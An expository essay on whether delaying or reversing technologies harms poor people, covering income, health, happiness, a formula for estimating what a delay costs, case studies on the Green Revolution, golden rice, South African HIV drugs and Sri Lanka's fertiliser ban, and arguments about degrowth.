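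However, a country can have a technology and hardly use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Comin and Martí Mestieri used data on 25 technologies and 139 countries to estimate that non-Western countries use a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones, after allowing for the effect of income on demand. Differences in how quickly countries adopted technologies explain much of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, while differences in how intensively they used them explain the divergence in the twentieth. Fink and colleagues give a similar figure of 53% for developing economies, though they see signs that the gap is closing for technologies introduced since 2000.

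So ending a pause may do no more than bring a technology into the country. Whether it then raises many people's incomes depends on what they can afford to do with it.

### A trial of household electricity in Kenya

The economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram tested this claim with electricity, in a randomised trial published in 2020. The trial covered 150 rural communities in western Kenya that already had a transformer but where most homes had no connection. The researchers chose 75 of these at random and offered households there a subsidised connection for $284, $171 or nothing, depending on the community. Households in the other 75 could still connect at the full price of $398.

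Nearly every household accepted a free electricity connection, but only about a quarter paid $171 for one and fewer than one in ten paid $284. Roughly 16 and 32 months after households were connected, the researchers found no meaningful effect on their economic circumstances, health or children's education, and no sign that unconnected neighbours had benefited. Judging by what people would pay, a connection was worth about $150 to the average household, but it cost about $660 to supply, even when a whole community was connected at once.

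This is strong evidence against the assumption that a useful technology will quickly make poor people better off. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram discuss several reasons for the low demand and small gains. Newly connected households used very little power, partly because they could not afford many appliances. Many households could not borrow, and more said they would buy a connection if they could pay for it over time. Connections took months to arrive, and nearly a fifth of the transformers had a blackout that lasted for months. Contractors used fewer poles than they charged for, which raised the cost of each connection.

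What people will pay for a connection depends on what they have. A family that earns a few dollars a day may want electric light badly and still refuse to pay $171 for it. The $150 figure therefore reflects a bigger improvement in poor people's lives than the same sum spent by somebody rich. The subsidy still isn't justified, though, if the same $660 would have done more for the family as cash or medical care.

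The trial also measured only the effect of extending the grid its last few hundred metres. The communities without subsidies had transformers too, so their schools, shops and mills could already have power. Taryn Dinkelman had earlier studied a much bigger change in South Africa, where the grid reached whole communities for the first time. She used the slope of the land, which affects the cost of laying power lines, to separate the effect of electricity from other differences between places. She found that women's employment rose by about nine percentage points. Her method assumes that slope did not affect jobs in some other way, so her result is less secure than one from a randomised trial, but it covers the effect of the grid as a whole.

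A government that postponed household electricity connections for two or three years and spent the money on vaccines would probably do little harm. The Kenyan results are much weaker evidence about a fifty-year ban on electrification, which would also keep out factories and leave hospitals without refrigerators.

### Income, medicine and survival

The link to survival has firmer support. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. On the resulting *Preston curve*, extra income goes with large gains in life expectancy among poor countries and smaller gains among richer ones. *Global divergence in critical income for adult and childhood survival* recounts that Preston also compared the curve across decades and found that it had moved upwards over the twentieth century, so people lived longer at any given income.

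Figures from *Wealthier is Healthier* (Pritchett and Summers, 1996) show the shift clearly. The paper divides countries into four equal groups by income, once for 1960 and once for 1990. The table compares groups from the two years, with incomes in price-adjusted 1985 dollars.

| Group of countries | Income per person | Life expectancy | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-poorest quarter, 1960 | $1,069 | 43 | 153 |
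| Poorest quarter, 1990 | $660 | 50 | 114 |
| Richest quarter, 1960 | $5,172 | 67 | 41 |
| Second-richest quarter, 1990 | $3,795 | 69 | 34 |

In 1990, people in the poorest countries had 38% less income than people in the second-poorest group of countries had in 1960, yet they lived seven years longer.

Preston estimated that rising incomes explained only about 10% to 25% of the growth in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He attributed the rest to other factors, including medical progress. *Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022) confirms that the curve relating life expectancy to income shifted upward over 150 years, and attributes the shift to both economic growth and advances in medical knowledge.

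People in a poor country can live much longer without the country first becoming rich. The upward shift suggests that new treatments are part of the reason, so a country without a vaccine may not be able to make up for it by growing a little faster. A government that blocks new treatments keeps its people nearer to an older curve, even if their incomes keep rising. But the shift also includes the effects of things that nobody can patent, such as knowing that dirty water spreads disease, so only part of it is at stake when a company withholds a drug.

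Income still has its own effect, though it is hard to measure. Richer countries may have healthier children because money buys food, clean water and clinics. But healthy people may also earn more, and a good government may improve both health and income. Pritchett and Summers tried to separate these explanations with data from 58 developing countries between 1960 and 1985.

In a simple comparison between countries, 1% more income went with 0.71% fewer infant deaths. Comparing changes within each country over five-year periods, which removes the influence of lasting features such as climate, reduced the figure to 0.24%, and also allowing for schooling reduced it to 0.19%. So most of the simple relationship came from other differences between rich and poor countries.

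They then looked only at changes in income that seemed to have nothing to do with health, a method economists call *instrumental variables*. For example, if the world price of a country's main export collapses, its income falls for reasons unrelated to its clinics. These price changes gave an estimate of 0.98%, but it was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero. Differences in investment gave a more precise 0.35%. They also tried the black-market premium on foreign currency, but rejected it because the premium soars during social unrest, which harms children directly. Using all their sources except the premium gave 0.29%.

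Pritchett and Summers concluded that, in the long run, 1% more income reduces infant and child deaths by 0.2% to 0.4%. They calculated that 1% more income across the developing world would have prevented as many as 53,000 child deaths a year around 1990. A 1% rise would prevent fewer deaths now, because far fewer children die. The main weakness is that their most convincing source of variation in income, world prices, gave a very imprecise estimate. The more precise estimate relies on investment, which a good government might raise while also improving health care.

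Suppose 1% more income reduces infant deaths by 0.3%. A technology that raised incomes by 10% would then prevent about three deaths per 1,000 births in the poorest quarter of countries in 1990, but only one in the second-richest quarter. This supports the claim that the poor gain most, at least in survival.

Medicine can matter more than growth. After allowing for income, schooling and fixed differences between countries, Pritchett and Summers found that infant mortality fell by about 5% every five years, perhaps because of better health technology. They estimated that a country that missed one of these five-year falls would need 14% to 29% more income to make up for it.

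### Income and happiness

Longer and richer lives might still not be happier. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier since the 1940s despite large rises in income. Easterlin explained this finding, now called the *Easterlin paradox*, by arguing that people judge their incomes by what others have, so a raise makes one person happier but has little effect if everyone gets one.

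If this holds in poor countries too, a technology that makes everyone richer may add little to well-being, so delaying it may do little harm. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008, using surveys from many more countries. They found that people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives than people in poor countries, by about as much as the gap between rich and poor people within a country would predict. Comparison alone cannot explain the gap between countries, because most people in a poor country compare themselves with neighbours who are also poor. Stevenson and Wolfers also found that satisfaction tended to rise as countries' economies grew, although the United States was an exception.

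Easterlin replied that they had confused short-term swings with long-term trends, since happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards. Over longer periods, he and his colleagues still found no relationship between growth and happiness. Their most striking example is China, where consumption per person roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2010. Life satisfaction there fell for more than a decade and then recovered, without the large rise one would expect from such growth. They blamed unemployment and the loss of the old safety net. That explanation suggests that growth can bring other changes that cancel its benefits, not that income does nothing for poor people.

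Strong evidence shows that people in rich countries are more satisfied with their lives, but the evidence on long-term trends is disputed. Few long-running surveys cover the poorest countries, where the question matters most. People may also judge their lives by a higher standard as their lives improve, so that a seven out of ten describes a better life than it did for their parents.

Stevenson and Wolfers found that satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income. In later work with Daniel Sacks, they put the relationship at about

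*W* = *a* + 0.35 ln(*y*)

where *W* is life satisfaction in standard deviations, *y* is income and *a* is a constant. On this formula, doubling someone's income adds about 0.24 of a standard deviation, whether it goes from $500 to $1,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. An extra $500 therefore does about seventy times as much for the person on $500 as for the person on $50,000, whose satisfaction it raises by only 0.0035.

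But under this formula, the poor gain most from a technology only if they get a large enough share of the money it brings in. A technology that raises every income by 10% adds the same amount to everyone's satisfaction, and one that raises only rich people's incomes adds nothing to the satisfaction of the poor.

Happiness surveys also leave out people who have died, so a vaccine could give thousands of children another sixty years of life without changing average satisfaction. Even if Easterlin is right about income, then, his argument barely affects the case against delaying a medicine.

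### Sen's argument for capabilities

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks we should measure people's *capabilities* rather than their income or happiness. Capabilities are what people are really able to do and be, such as living a long life, reading, moving about freely or taking part in public affairs. Income is useful because of what it lets people do, but the same income lets some people do more than others. Someone who cannot walk, for example, needs more money than other people to get around.

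Some poor places have done very well by this standard. Sen often pointed to the Indian state of Kerala, where people lived far longer than its low income would suggest. In Pritchett and Summers's data, Sri Lanka was in the second-poorest quarter of countries in 1990, but only 19 of every 1,000 infants died there, compared with 25 in Trinidad and Tobago, which was in the richest quarter.

Sen distrusts reports of happiness because people with little hope of improvement may learn to expect less. He cites a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, who were among the most deprived people in the region. If we relied on these answers, we would conclude that the widows needed less help than the widowers.

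Sen's approach makes some pauses look less serious and others more so. In Kenya, a connection to a grid that fails for months gives a family few new capabilities, so delaying it takes little from them. But a ban on contraceptives or mobile phones could seriously limit what people can do, even if it hardly changed their incomes or their answers to a survey. Sen also values the ability to choose in itself, so it matters whether villagers turn down a technology themselves or a government turns it down for them.

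### A future without industry

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise researchers who study threats to humanity's survival for assuming that a good future must be technologically advanced. One of these researchers is the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* counts a permanent collapse of civilisation, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that if people care most about virtue, freedom or equality, "it is unclear why" they should find a lasting future without industry abhorrent.

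One critic answered online that a future in which 48.6% of infants and children die is abhorrent. That figure is close to published estimates. Volk and Atkinson's *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (2013) combined 20 samples from hunter-gatherer societies with 43 from historical ones, and estimated that 27% of infants died in their first year and 47.5% of children, including those infants, died before puberty. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) gives the study's average for hunter-gatherers alone as 48.8%. Today about 4% of children worldwide die before age 15, and the highest national rate is 15%, in Niger.

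Most of the hunter-gatherer samples come from modern groups, many on poor land, so they may not represent the distant past well. But slow population growth in the past also supports the estimates, because couples had many children. If couples have four children on average and the population stays the same size, about half of those children must either die before becoming parents or have no children themselves. Child deaths were also common in farming societies without industry. About 40% of Swedish children died before the age of 15 between 1750 and 1780.

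A future society without industry might do better than these figures suggest, because it could still know about germs and clean water. The Preston curve shows how much knowledge can help people with very low incomes. But such a society would struggle to make vaccines and antibiotics on a large scale, so its child mortality rate would probably be much higher than the world's is now.

In defence of Cremer and Kemp, their main objection is to a definition of existential catastrophe that puts a fair and sustainable society with little technological progress in the same category as nuclear extinction. Child mortality does not show that the two are equally bad. In a forum discussion of *Democratising Risk*, they also said they took no position on *degrowth*, a planned reduction of production in rich countries. But a commenter there complained that phrases like "it is unclear why" let them pass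 over obvious counterarguments, which surely include child mortality.

The values they name do not solve the problem, because a child who dies at two never gets to exercise freedom or virtue. In the past even the rich lost many of their children, but few people who care about equality want to achieve it by letting everyone's children die. A defender of life without industry could still argue that people would be happier in other ways. Cold Takes' *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* found that hunger and violence were probably worse before agriculture, but that it is unknown how mental health compared. Adults who choose such a life may accept that uncertainty for themselves, but their children would bear most of the risk without having chosen it.

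## Calculating what a delay or a reversal costs

If a technology improves poor people's lives, we can estimate what they lose when it arrives late. The basic calculation uses only four numbers, but all of them are easy to get wrong, and some widely quoted estimates are far too high.

### The basic calculation

The simplest kind of delay moves a technology's whole adoption curve, the rise in its use from the first users to the last, to a later date without changing its shape. The total loss is then

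*L* = *N* × *a* × *e* × *D*

where *N* is the population, *a* the share of people who eventually use the technology, *e* the yearly benefit to each user and *D* the length of the delay in years.

Suppose a region has 10 million people, and 60% of them would eventually use a water filter that prevents one death a year for every 1,000 users. With 6 million users, the filters would prevent 6,000 deaths a year, so a five-year delay would result in 30,000 more deaths.

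The final share is the right one to use, even though hardly anyone would have had a filter in the first year, because the region stays behind after the delay ends. Suppose use would have risen steadily from nothing to 60% over ten years. During the five-year delay, an average of 15% of people would have been using filters, so 7,500 people die for lack of one. Over the next five years, use is 30 percentage points lower than it would have been, and another 15,000 people die. A further 7,500 die in the five years after that, as the region catches up. Three quarters of the deaths therefore happen after the delay is over, when few people would think to blame it.

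The formula assumes that the population and the benefit stay the same, and that people keep using the technology for a long time. If piped water made the filters unnecessary eight years after their original launch date, the delay would cause 16,500 deaths instead of 30,000. The table shows how some other changes affect the answer.

| Change to the example | Effect on the calculation | Lives lost |
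|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million × 0.6 × 0.001 × 5 | 30,000 |
| People without filters boil their water, which prevents 0.4 deaths per 1,000 a year | The filter's extra benefit falls to 0.6 per 1,000 | 18,000 |
| After the delay, use reaches 60% in five years instead of ten | The region catches up by year ten | 15,000 |
| The filter itself causes 0.1 deaths per 1,000 users a year | The net benefit falls to 0.9 per 1,000 | 27,000 |
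| All three | Net benefit of 0.5 per 1,000, with faster catch-up | 7,500 |

A delay can also make a technology safer. Suppose the first filters release a chemical that kills one user in 5,000 each year, and testing during the delay removes it. After subtracting the deaths the original filters would have caused, the delay leads to 24,000 additional deaths. At full use, the safer filters save 1,200 more lives a year than the originals would have, so making up for the delay would take about 20 years of full use. If people using the original filters would soon have noticed the fault anyway, the safer filters might never make up for the delay.

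A reversal causes losses sooner because people are already using the technology. If a government banned the filters for five years once 60% of people had them, all 30,000 deaths would happen during the ban. If use then took another ten years to climb back to 60%, 30,000 more people would die. Some users might end up worse off than before they had filters, because they had stopped boiling their water or maintaining their old wells.

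### The Green Revolution

To calculate the effect of a delay, researchers have to work out what would have happened without it. Simply comparing countries that adopted high-yielding crops with countries that did not would be misleading, because a well-run country might adopt new seeds sooner and also have faster economic growth for other reasons.

Gollin and colleagues relied instead on the dates when international breeding centres released the new seeds. The centres released high-yielding wheat in 1965 and rice and maize in 1966, but sorghum only in 1983 and cassava in 1984. These dates depended largely on how much breeders in rich countries already knew about each crop and very little on the prospects of any particular poor country.

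They first compared different crops within the same country, using data from 90 developing countries between 1945 and 2010. Rice and cassava farmers in one country live under the same government and have much the same weather, so if rice yields pull ahead of cassava yields after 1966, the new seeds are probably the reason. Before the new seeds were released, yields of the crops that later benefited had followed the same trend as yields of other crops. Ten years after a release, yields of the crops that benefited were 9% higher than they would otherwise have been, and after forty years 75% higher.

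The next step was to predict how much each country would gain, given the mix of crops it grew in the early 1960s. By 2010, the new seeds had raised food crop yields by 44% in the average country, not counting the gains from moving land and workers to the improved crops. Countries that had specialised in wheat, rice and maize began to grow richer than the others around 1975.

The gain in income appears for wheat and maize as well as for rice. This makes it less likely that the gain came from export industries rather than seeds, even though those industries were also growing quickly in East Asia, where many rice-growing countries are.

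Gollin and colleagues calculated that income per person in the developing world would have been about half as high in 2010 if the Green Revolution had never happened. They consider this scenario somewhat implausible, because commercial breeders or national institutes might eventually have produced similar seeds. In their more realistic scenario, a ten-year delay, income per person in 2010 would have been 17%, or $1,273, lower. Losses over the 45 years to 2010 would have totaled $83 trillion, about as much as the world now produces in a year.

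The total includes losses in countries such as South Korea and Chile, which became fairly rich. Today's least developed countries would have lost much less, at $392 a person.

In the filter example, the effects of the delay disappear once use levels off, but the Green Revolution had not levelled off by 2010, so a delay that began in 1965 would still have been lowering incomes then. Breeders kept improving the seeds, and higher yields let workers leave farming for better-paid jobs. Families also had fewer children, so a larger share of the population was of working age, which accounts for about a fifth of the gain in income.

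The estimates have wide margins of error. Gollin and colleagues also warn that they left out effects on world prices and trade, the health benefits of more food, and environmental damage.

Average income also doesn't show that some farmers became poorer. The new wheat and rice did best with fertiliser, which many poor farmers could not afford. As harvests grew, grain prices fell, which helped people who bought their food but reduced the income of farmers who still grew the old varieties. Some smallholders and labourers had to leave the land. A ten-year delay would have protected their livelihoods for a while, but it would also have kept food more expensive for the urban poor.

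The environmental effects are mixed too. Fertiliser polluted rivers and added to greenhouse gases, but Gollin and colleagues found that higher yields led farmers to use less land for crops than they otherwise would have. A delay would probably have meant clearing more forest or grassland.

### Golden rice in India

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in their grains. Scientists created golden rice by adding two genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene too. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

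These figures come from Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, who estimated that a ten-year delay had cost India about 1.4 million life-years. Their unit is the disability-adjusted life-year, which counts years lost to early death and also, at a reduced rate, years lived in poor health. They reached the figure as follows:

- Vitamin A deficiency costs India about 2.3 million life-years every year.
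- An earlier study had described an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for golden rice. They used the pessimistic one, in which the rice saves about 204,000 life-years a year, or 9% of the total.
- They assumed that farmers could have had the seeds from 2002 and that use would then have spread gradually.
- They added up the benefits over an unlimited future, counting each year's benefits as worth 3% less than the year before's. This gave 5.57 million life-years if the rice arrived in 2002 and 4.14 million if it arrived in 2012.

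The difference is about 1.4 million life-years. Without the 3% discount, they put the loss at 2.04 million.

As an estimate of the life-years eventually lost to a ten-year delay, this follows the same logic as the basic formula. But Wesseler and Zilberman say that India lost these life-years "over the past decade", which is inconsistent with their assumption that use would have spread gradually, because much of the loss would then have come after 2012.

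The Genetic Literacy Project exaggerated the result much more when it confused life-years with lives in its 2014 headline, *Golden Rice opposition has cost almost $2B and 1.4 million lives*. India's yearly loss of 2.3 million life-years includes about 71,600 child deaths. At the same ratio, 1.4 million life-years would mean about 44,000 deaths, roughly a thirtieth of the headline figure.

Wesseler and Zilberman also tried to measure the influence of the rice's opponents. In their model, a government approves the rice at once unless it fears some additional cost. They calculated that India's government must have feared a cost of at least $1.7 billion to justify waiting, and they treat this sum as an indicator of the opposition's power. But they calculated it from the delay, so if the rice was late because breeders had not finished it, their method would wrongly attribute that delay to the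 opponents.

### Was the rice ready, and would it have worked?

The golden rice that existed in 2002 contained only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. In 2005 scientists announced a version with more than twenty times as much. Breeders then had trouble getting the new genes into varieties that farmers would want to grow. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that golden rice had yielded less than local varieties in field trials. Researchers in India later found that the inserted genes in one version had disrupted a gene the plant needed, which stunted its growth. Developers switched to another version, which regulators eventually assessed.

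Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied to critics that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be available by 2002 and that regulation had delayed it. Regulators assess each insertion of new genes separately, and each assessment is expensive, so developers took one version forward at a time and had to go back if it failed. They could have tested several versions together if approval had been cheaper.

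This explains well why one bad version caused such a long delay, and it shows that technical and regulatory causes are hard to separate. But it does not justify the 2002 starting date, because no version with much beta-carotene existed then. If lighter regulation could have brought a useful rice to farmers by 2007, the delay up to 2012 was five years rather than ten, and the undiscounted loss was about 1 million life-years rather than 2 million.

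There is also some doubt about how well the rice works. Opponents claimed that a two-year-old would need to eat 3 kilograms of it a day, but they assumed the child got no vitamin A from anything else. A 2012 study of Chinese children found that half a cup could supply about 60% of a child's recommended daily intake. The journal retracted the study in 2015 because the researchers could not show that they had obtained proper consent, though it did not conclude that the measurements were false. Even if the measurements are right, they only show how much vitamin A a child can absorb from one meal, and researchers have yet to show that deficiency falls in a community that eats the rice every day.

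Vitamin capsules, fortified foods and more varied diets can also prevent deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that golden rice is unnecessary wherever affordable alternatives work, and that deficiency has already fallen in the Philippines. But they point out that deficiency remains common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, although the alternatives have been available for years. They cite an estimate that golden rice could save a year of healthy life in India for $3 to $19, less than other methods cost.

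Those savings depend on families choosing to eat yellow rice. *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), published by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops, summarises a survey of 333 Filipino adults. Respondents were most willing to eat the rice if they had reliable information and expected to find it in their local shops. However, survey answers are weak evidence of what people will buy.

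### Golden rice in the Philippine courts

In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow golden rice commercially, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety. The following year Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others asked the Supreme Court to stop it. They argued that officials had ignored uncertainties about the crop, which might irreversibly damage the ecosystem, according to *The Philippines Supreme Court Issues a Writ to Stop Commercial Propagation*, from IFOAM, the international organic farming movement.

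In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and ordered PhilRice to stop growing the rice commercially, citing the constitutional right to a healthy environment (Philippine News Agency, *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*). The country's national academy of science, NAST PHL, objected in *766 more National Scientists, Academicians and top scientists signed* that the ruling "unnecessarily delays its overdue innovations". PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force, according to a US government report described in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

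The ruling has not stopped all engineered rice. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) notes that a different variety, with extra iron and zinc, won approval for commercial growing in April 2026.

Responsibility for the delay is much clearer in the Philippines than in India, because a Philippine court revoked the rice's permit at the request of its opponents. But the yearly cost is probably smaller in the Philippines, because it has fewer people and has already reduced deficiency by other means.

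### South Africa's delayed HIV drugs

South Africa delayed providing HIV drugs that doctors already knew to be effective. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki announced that AZT, which treats HIV and helps prevent mothers from passing it to their babies, was toxic and that his government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. His government restricted the use of another drug, nevirapine, which donors had offered for free. It also delayed a $72 million grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal from the Global Fund, an international body that pays for HIV treatment.

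In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated how many people died because the government treated fewer AIDS patients than it could have. For each year, they judged what share of patients the country could realistically have treated, given falling drug prices and rising foreign aid. They then subtracted the share it did treat and multiplied the difference by the number of AIDS deaths.

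| Year | AIDS deaths | Share treated | Share the country could have treated | Deaths due to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

The total is 334,300 deaths, about 19% of all AIDS deaths in those years. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that treatment would have given each patient another 6.7 years of life on average, a deliberately low figure, so these patients lost about 2.2 million life-years because of the delay. They also estimated that 35,000 babies caught HIV because their mothers did not get nevirapine, which led to the loss of another 1.6 million life-years.

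The most debatable numbers are the shares of patients that South Africa could have treated. Botswana and Namibia, which had similar epidemics and similar resources per person, were treating 85% and 71% of patients by 2005, but Chigwedere and colleagues assumed only 50% for South Africa. Some caution was sensible, because South Africa had more than forty million people and needed a far larger programme than its two neighbours, which had about two million each. The estimated total falls to 226,800 deaths if South Africa could have reached only 40%, and rises to just over 500,000 if it could have matched Namibia.

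An earlier estimate by the economist Nicoli Nattrass compared the country with one of its own provinces, the Western Cape, which had defied national policy and provided the drugs. According to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, Nattrass calculated that 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 could have been prevented if the national government had provided the drugs at the same rate as the province. The Western Cape is richer than most provinces, so others might not have kept up with it. The two estimates also cover different periods, so their closeness is partly a coincidence. But two separate comparisons suggest that the delay killed hundreds of thousands of people.

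The estimate by Chigwedere and colleagues is probably too low in one respect, because they stopped counting at the end of 2005, when the country was still treating far fewer patients than it could have. As in the filter example, a late start continues to cause deaths until treatment catches up.

### Sri Lanka's ban on synthetic fertiliser

Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban was a reversal, since most of the country's rice farmers had been using synthetic fertiliser for decades. President Gotabaya Rajapaksa had promised in 2019 to move the country to organic farming over ten years, but in May 2021 his government banned imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides almost overnight. The government cited health and the environment, but it was also short of foreign currency, and fertiliser imports cost more than $200 million a year.

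Farmers had only a few months before planting the main rice crop, and there was far too little compost and manure to replace what they had lost. They could not simply return to the farming of the 1950s either, because their modern varieties needed plenty of fertiliser to do well. After months of protests, the government began to relax the ban in October and dropped most of it in late November, when many farmers had already planted.

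According to official figures, the main harvest of unmilled rice fell from 3.1 million tonnes in early 2021 to about 1.9 million in early 2022. The smaller second harvest fell from 2.1 million to 1.5 million tonnes. Tea production also fell, which cost the country export earnings. The price of rice roughly doubled between early 2021 and mid-2022, and the government promised rice farmers about $200 million in compensation.

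The ban surely caused much of the fall in the main harvest, but it is hard to say how much:

- *World prices.* Urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, roughly tripled in price during 2021. Even without a ban, a government short of foreign currency might have imported less.
- *The baseline.* The previous year's harvest was close to a record. Drought had cut the total for 2017 to about 2.4 million tonnes, well below the 3.4 million of 2022.
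- *Pesticides.* The government banned these at the same time, so the fall in the harvest does not show the effect of losing fertiliser alone.

The second harvest is weaker evidence because farmers planted it after the ban had ended. By then fertiliser was scarce and very expensive, fuel was running out, and the country had stopped paying its foreign debts.

Prices are an even worse guide to the effect of the ban. Food already cost about 22% more in December 2021 than a year earlier, before the poor main harvest came in. By September 2022 annual food inflation had reached about 95%, but the rupee had lost more than 40% of its value that spring, which made all imports more expensive. The ban contributed to the currency crisis, since the country had to import more rice and had less tea to sell. But heavy foreign debt, tax cuts and the collapse of tourism during the pandemic had already brought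 the country close to one.

The ban therefore probably caused most of the 1.1 million tonne shortfall in the main harvest, part of the later shortfall, and only a small part of the inflation. A slower change might have done much less damage, because farmers could have tested organic methods on part of their land before giving up fertiliser on the rest.

### How far to trust each estimate

The four estimates differ greatly in how well we know what would have happened otherwise. The table lists them from the most secure to the least.

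| Case | Comparison | Estimated loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African HIV drugs | Treatment that neighbouring countries achieved | 334,300 deaths and 35,000 infected babies | How fast a larger country could have expanded treatment |
| Green Revolution | Crops and countries that got new seeds later | 17% of income per person in 2010 after a ten-year delay | The step from higher yields to higher national income |
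| Sri Lankan fertiliser ban | The previous year's harvest | Most of 1.1 million tonnes of rice in the main season | A currency crisis and high world prices at the same time |
| Golden rice in India | A forecast of what the rice would do from 2002 | 1.4 million life-years | No country had used the rice, and no useful version existed in 2002 |

This order does not depend on the size of the loss. Golden rice could save far more than 204,000 life-years a year in India, since that figure comes from Wesseler and Zilberman's pessimistic scenario. But showing that a delay has already killed people requires evidence like that from South Africa, where the drugs had passed clinical trials and other governments in the region were already providing them.

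### Common errors in delay estimates

The same mistakes appear in arguments about very different technologies.

*Counting full adoption from day one.* An official who ended the five-year delay to the water filters and announced that it had already killed 30,000 people would be overstating the deaths so far by a factor of four. The other deaths are still to come, and counting them as past deaths makes it easy to miss that distributing filters faster than originally planned may prevent some of them.

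Critics of a ban can wrongly blame one actor for a loss with many causes. The Scientific American opinion article *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* attributes the whole Indian loss to opponents of the rice. But as with the clinics that had no refrigerators, opponents caused only the part of the loss that came after breeders would have finished their work. Critics who add up separate estimates for regulators, campaigners and politicians may also count the same deaths more than once.

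An estimate of the harm done by a delay should also count the harm the delay prevented. In 1999 the manufacturer of the first rotavirus vaccine withdrew it in the United States after doctors found that it caused a dangerous bowel blockage in about one infant in 10,000. The withdrawal was reasonable for American children, who rarely died from the severe diarrhoea that rotavirus causes. But the balance of risks was different in developing countries, where rotavirus killed about one child in 300. Among a million children there, the vaccine might have caused 100 blockages, and it would have saved about 1,700 lives if it had prevented even half of the deaths from rotavirus. New rotavirus vaccines did not come into wide use until 2006, and in poor countries the years without one probably led to far more deaths than they prevented.

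## Weighing the degrowth objection

The estimate of what a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have cost counts a dollar lost in South Korea, which is now rich, the same as a dollar lost in Malawi. Supporters of degrowth would object that extra income does little good once a country is rich, and that rich countries harm people elsewhere by pursuing it. If they are right, slowing some technologies could help poor people, though critics think it would keep them poor.

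### What degrowth authors propose, and for whom

The anthropologist Jason Hickel, in *What does degrowth mean?* (2021), defines degrowth as a planned reduction of energy and resource use that brings the economy back into balance with the living world, reduces inequality and improves well-being. *Unlocking wise digital techno-futures* (Pansera, Ehlers and Kerschner, 2019) quotes a broader definition, co-written by the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis, which adds that markets should play a smaller part in people's lives.

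Lang (2024) notes in *Degrowth, global asymmetries, and ecosocial justice* that most degrowth authors intend their proposals for rich countries. In *The anti-colonial politics of degrowth* (2021), Hickel wants energy and material use to fall in rich countries and rise in poorer ones until both reach a level the planet can sustain, so it is wrong to accuse him of wanting to keep poor countries poor. Parrique (2025), in *Defining degrowth*, complains that critics keep misdescribing the idea, for example as a centrally planned recession.

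The accusation fits the French economist Serge Latouche slightly better. He saw no need for African countries to consume less, but he wrote in 2004 that degrowth should apply to the South as well as the North, so that Southern societies would not follow the North into a dead end. Fevereiro and Lowe (2025), in *Macroeconomic implications for the Global South of a green transition*, place him in a cultural strand of degrowth rooted in post-development thought, which rejects the idea of development itself. Hickel belongs mainly to an ecological strand, whose claims are easier to test with numbers.

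### The case for shrinking rich economies

Hickel argues that people already use more energy and materials than the planet can sustain, and that rich countries are responsible for most of the excess. He puts their material use at 28 tons a person each year, four times the sustainable amount. He adds that they depend on poorer countries, which supply them with a net 10.1 billion tons of raw materials and 379 billion hours of labour a year, counting what went into traded goods. He concludes that, because people can live well on much less than rich countries consume, rich countries should shrink and leave poorer ones free to use their labour and resources for their own needs.

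The labour figure equals the full-time work of about 190 million people. It shows that poorer countries put more work into this trade than they get back, but not that the workers would be better off without it, which depends on what else they could do. A garment worker in Bangladesh might gain a great deal if buyers paid more for the same shirt, but lose her livelihood if they stopped ordering it.

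### How much energy a decent life needs

In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues tested the claim that people can live well on much less. They listed the goods that a decent life requires, multiplied the amount of each by the energy needed to supply it, and totalled the results for each of 119 countries. In their model, a household of four has 60 square metres of space, a cooker, a fridge-freezer and one laptop, and everyone over ten has a phone. Each person gets 50 litres of water a day, about 4 kilograms of new clothes a year and at least 5,000 kilometres of travel. The model also includes schools, hospitals, roads and the energy used to build them.

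"Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy" estimates that decent living for everyone in 2050 would require 15.3 gigajoules per person a year, roughly the energy in 450 litres of petrol. The world total would be 149 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules), over 60% less than people use now.

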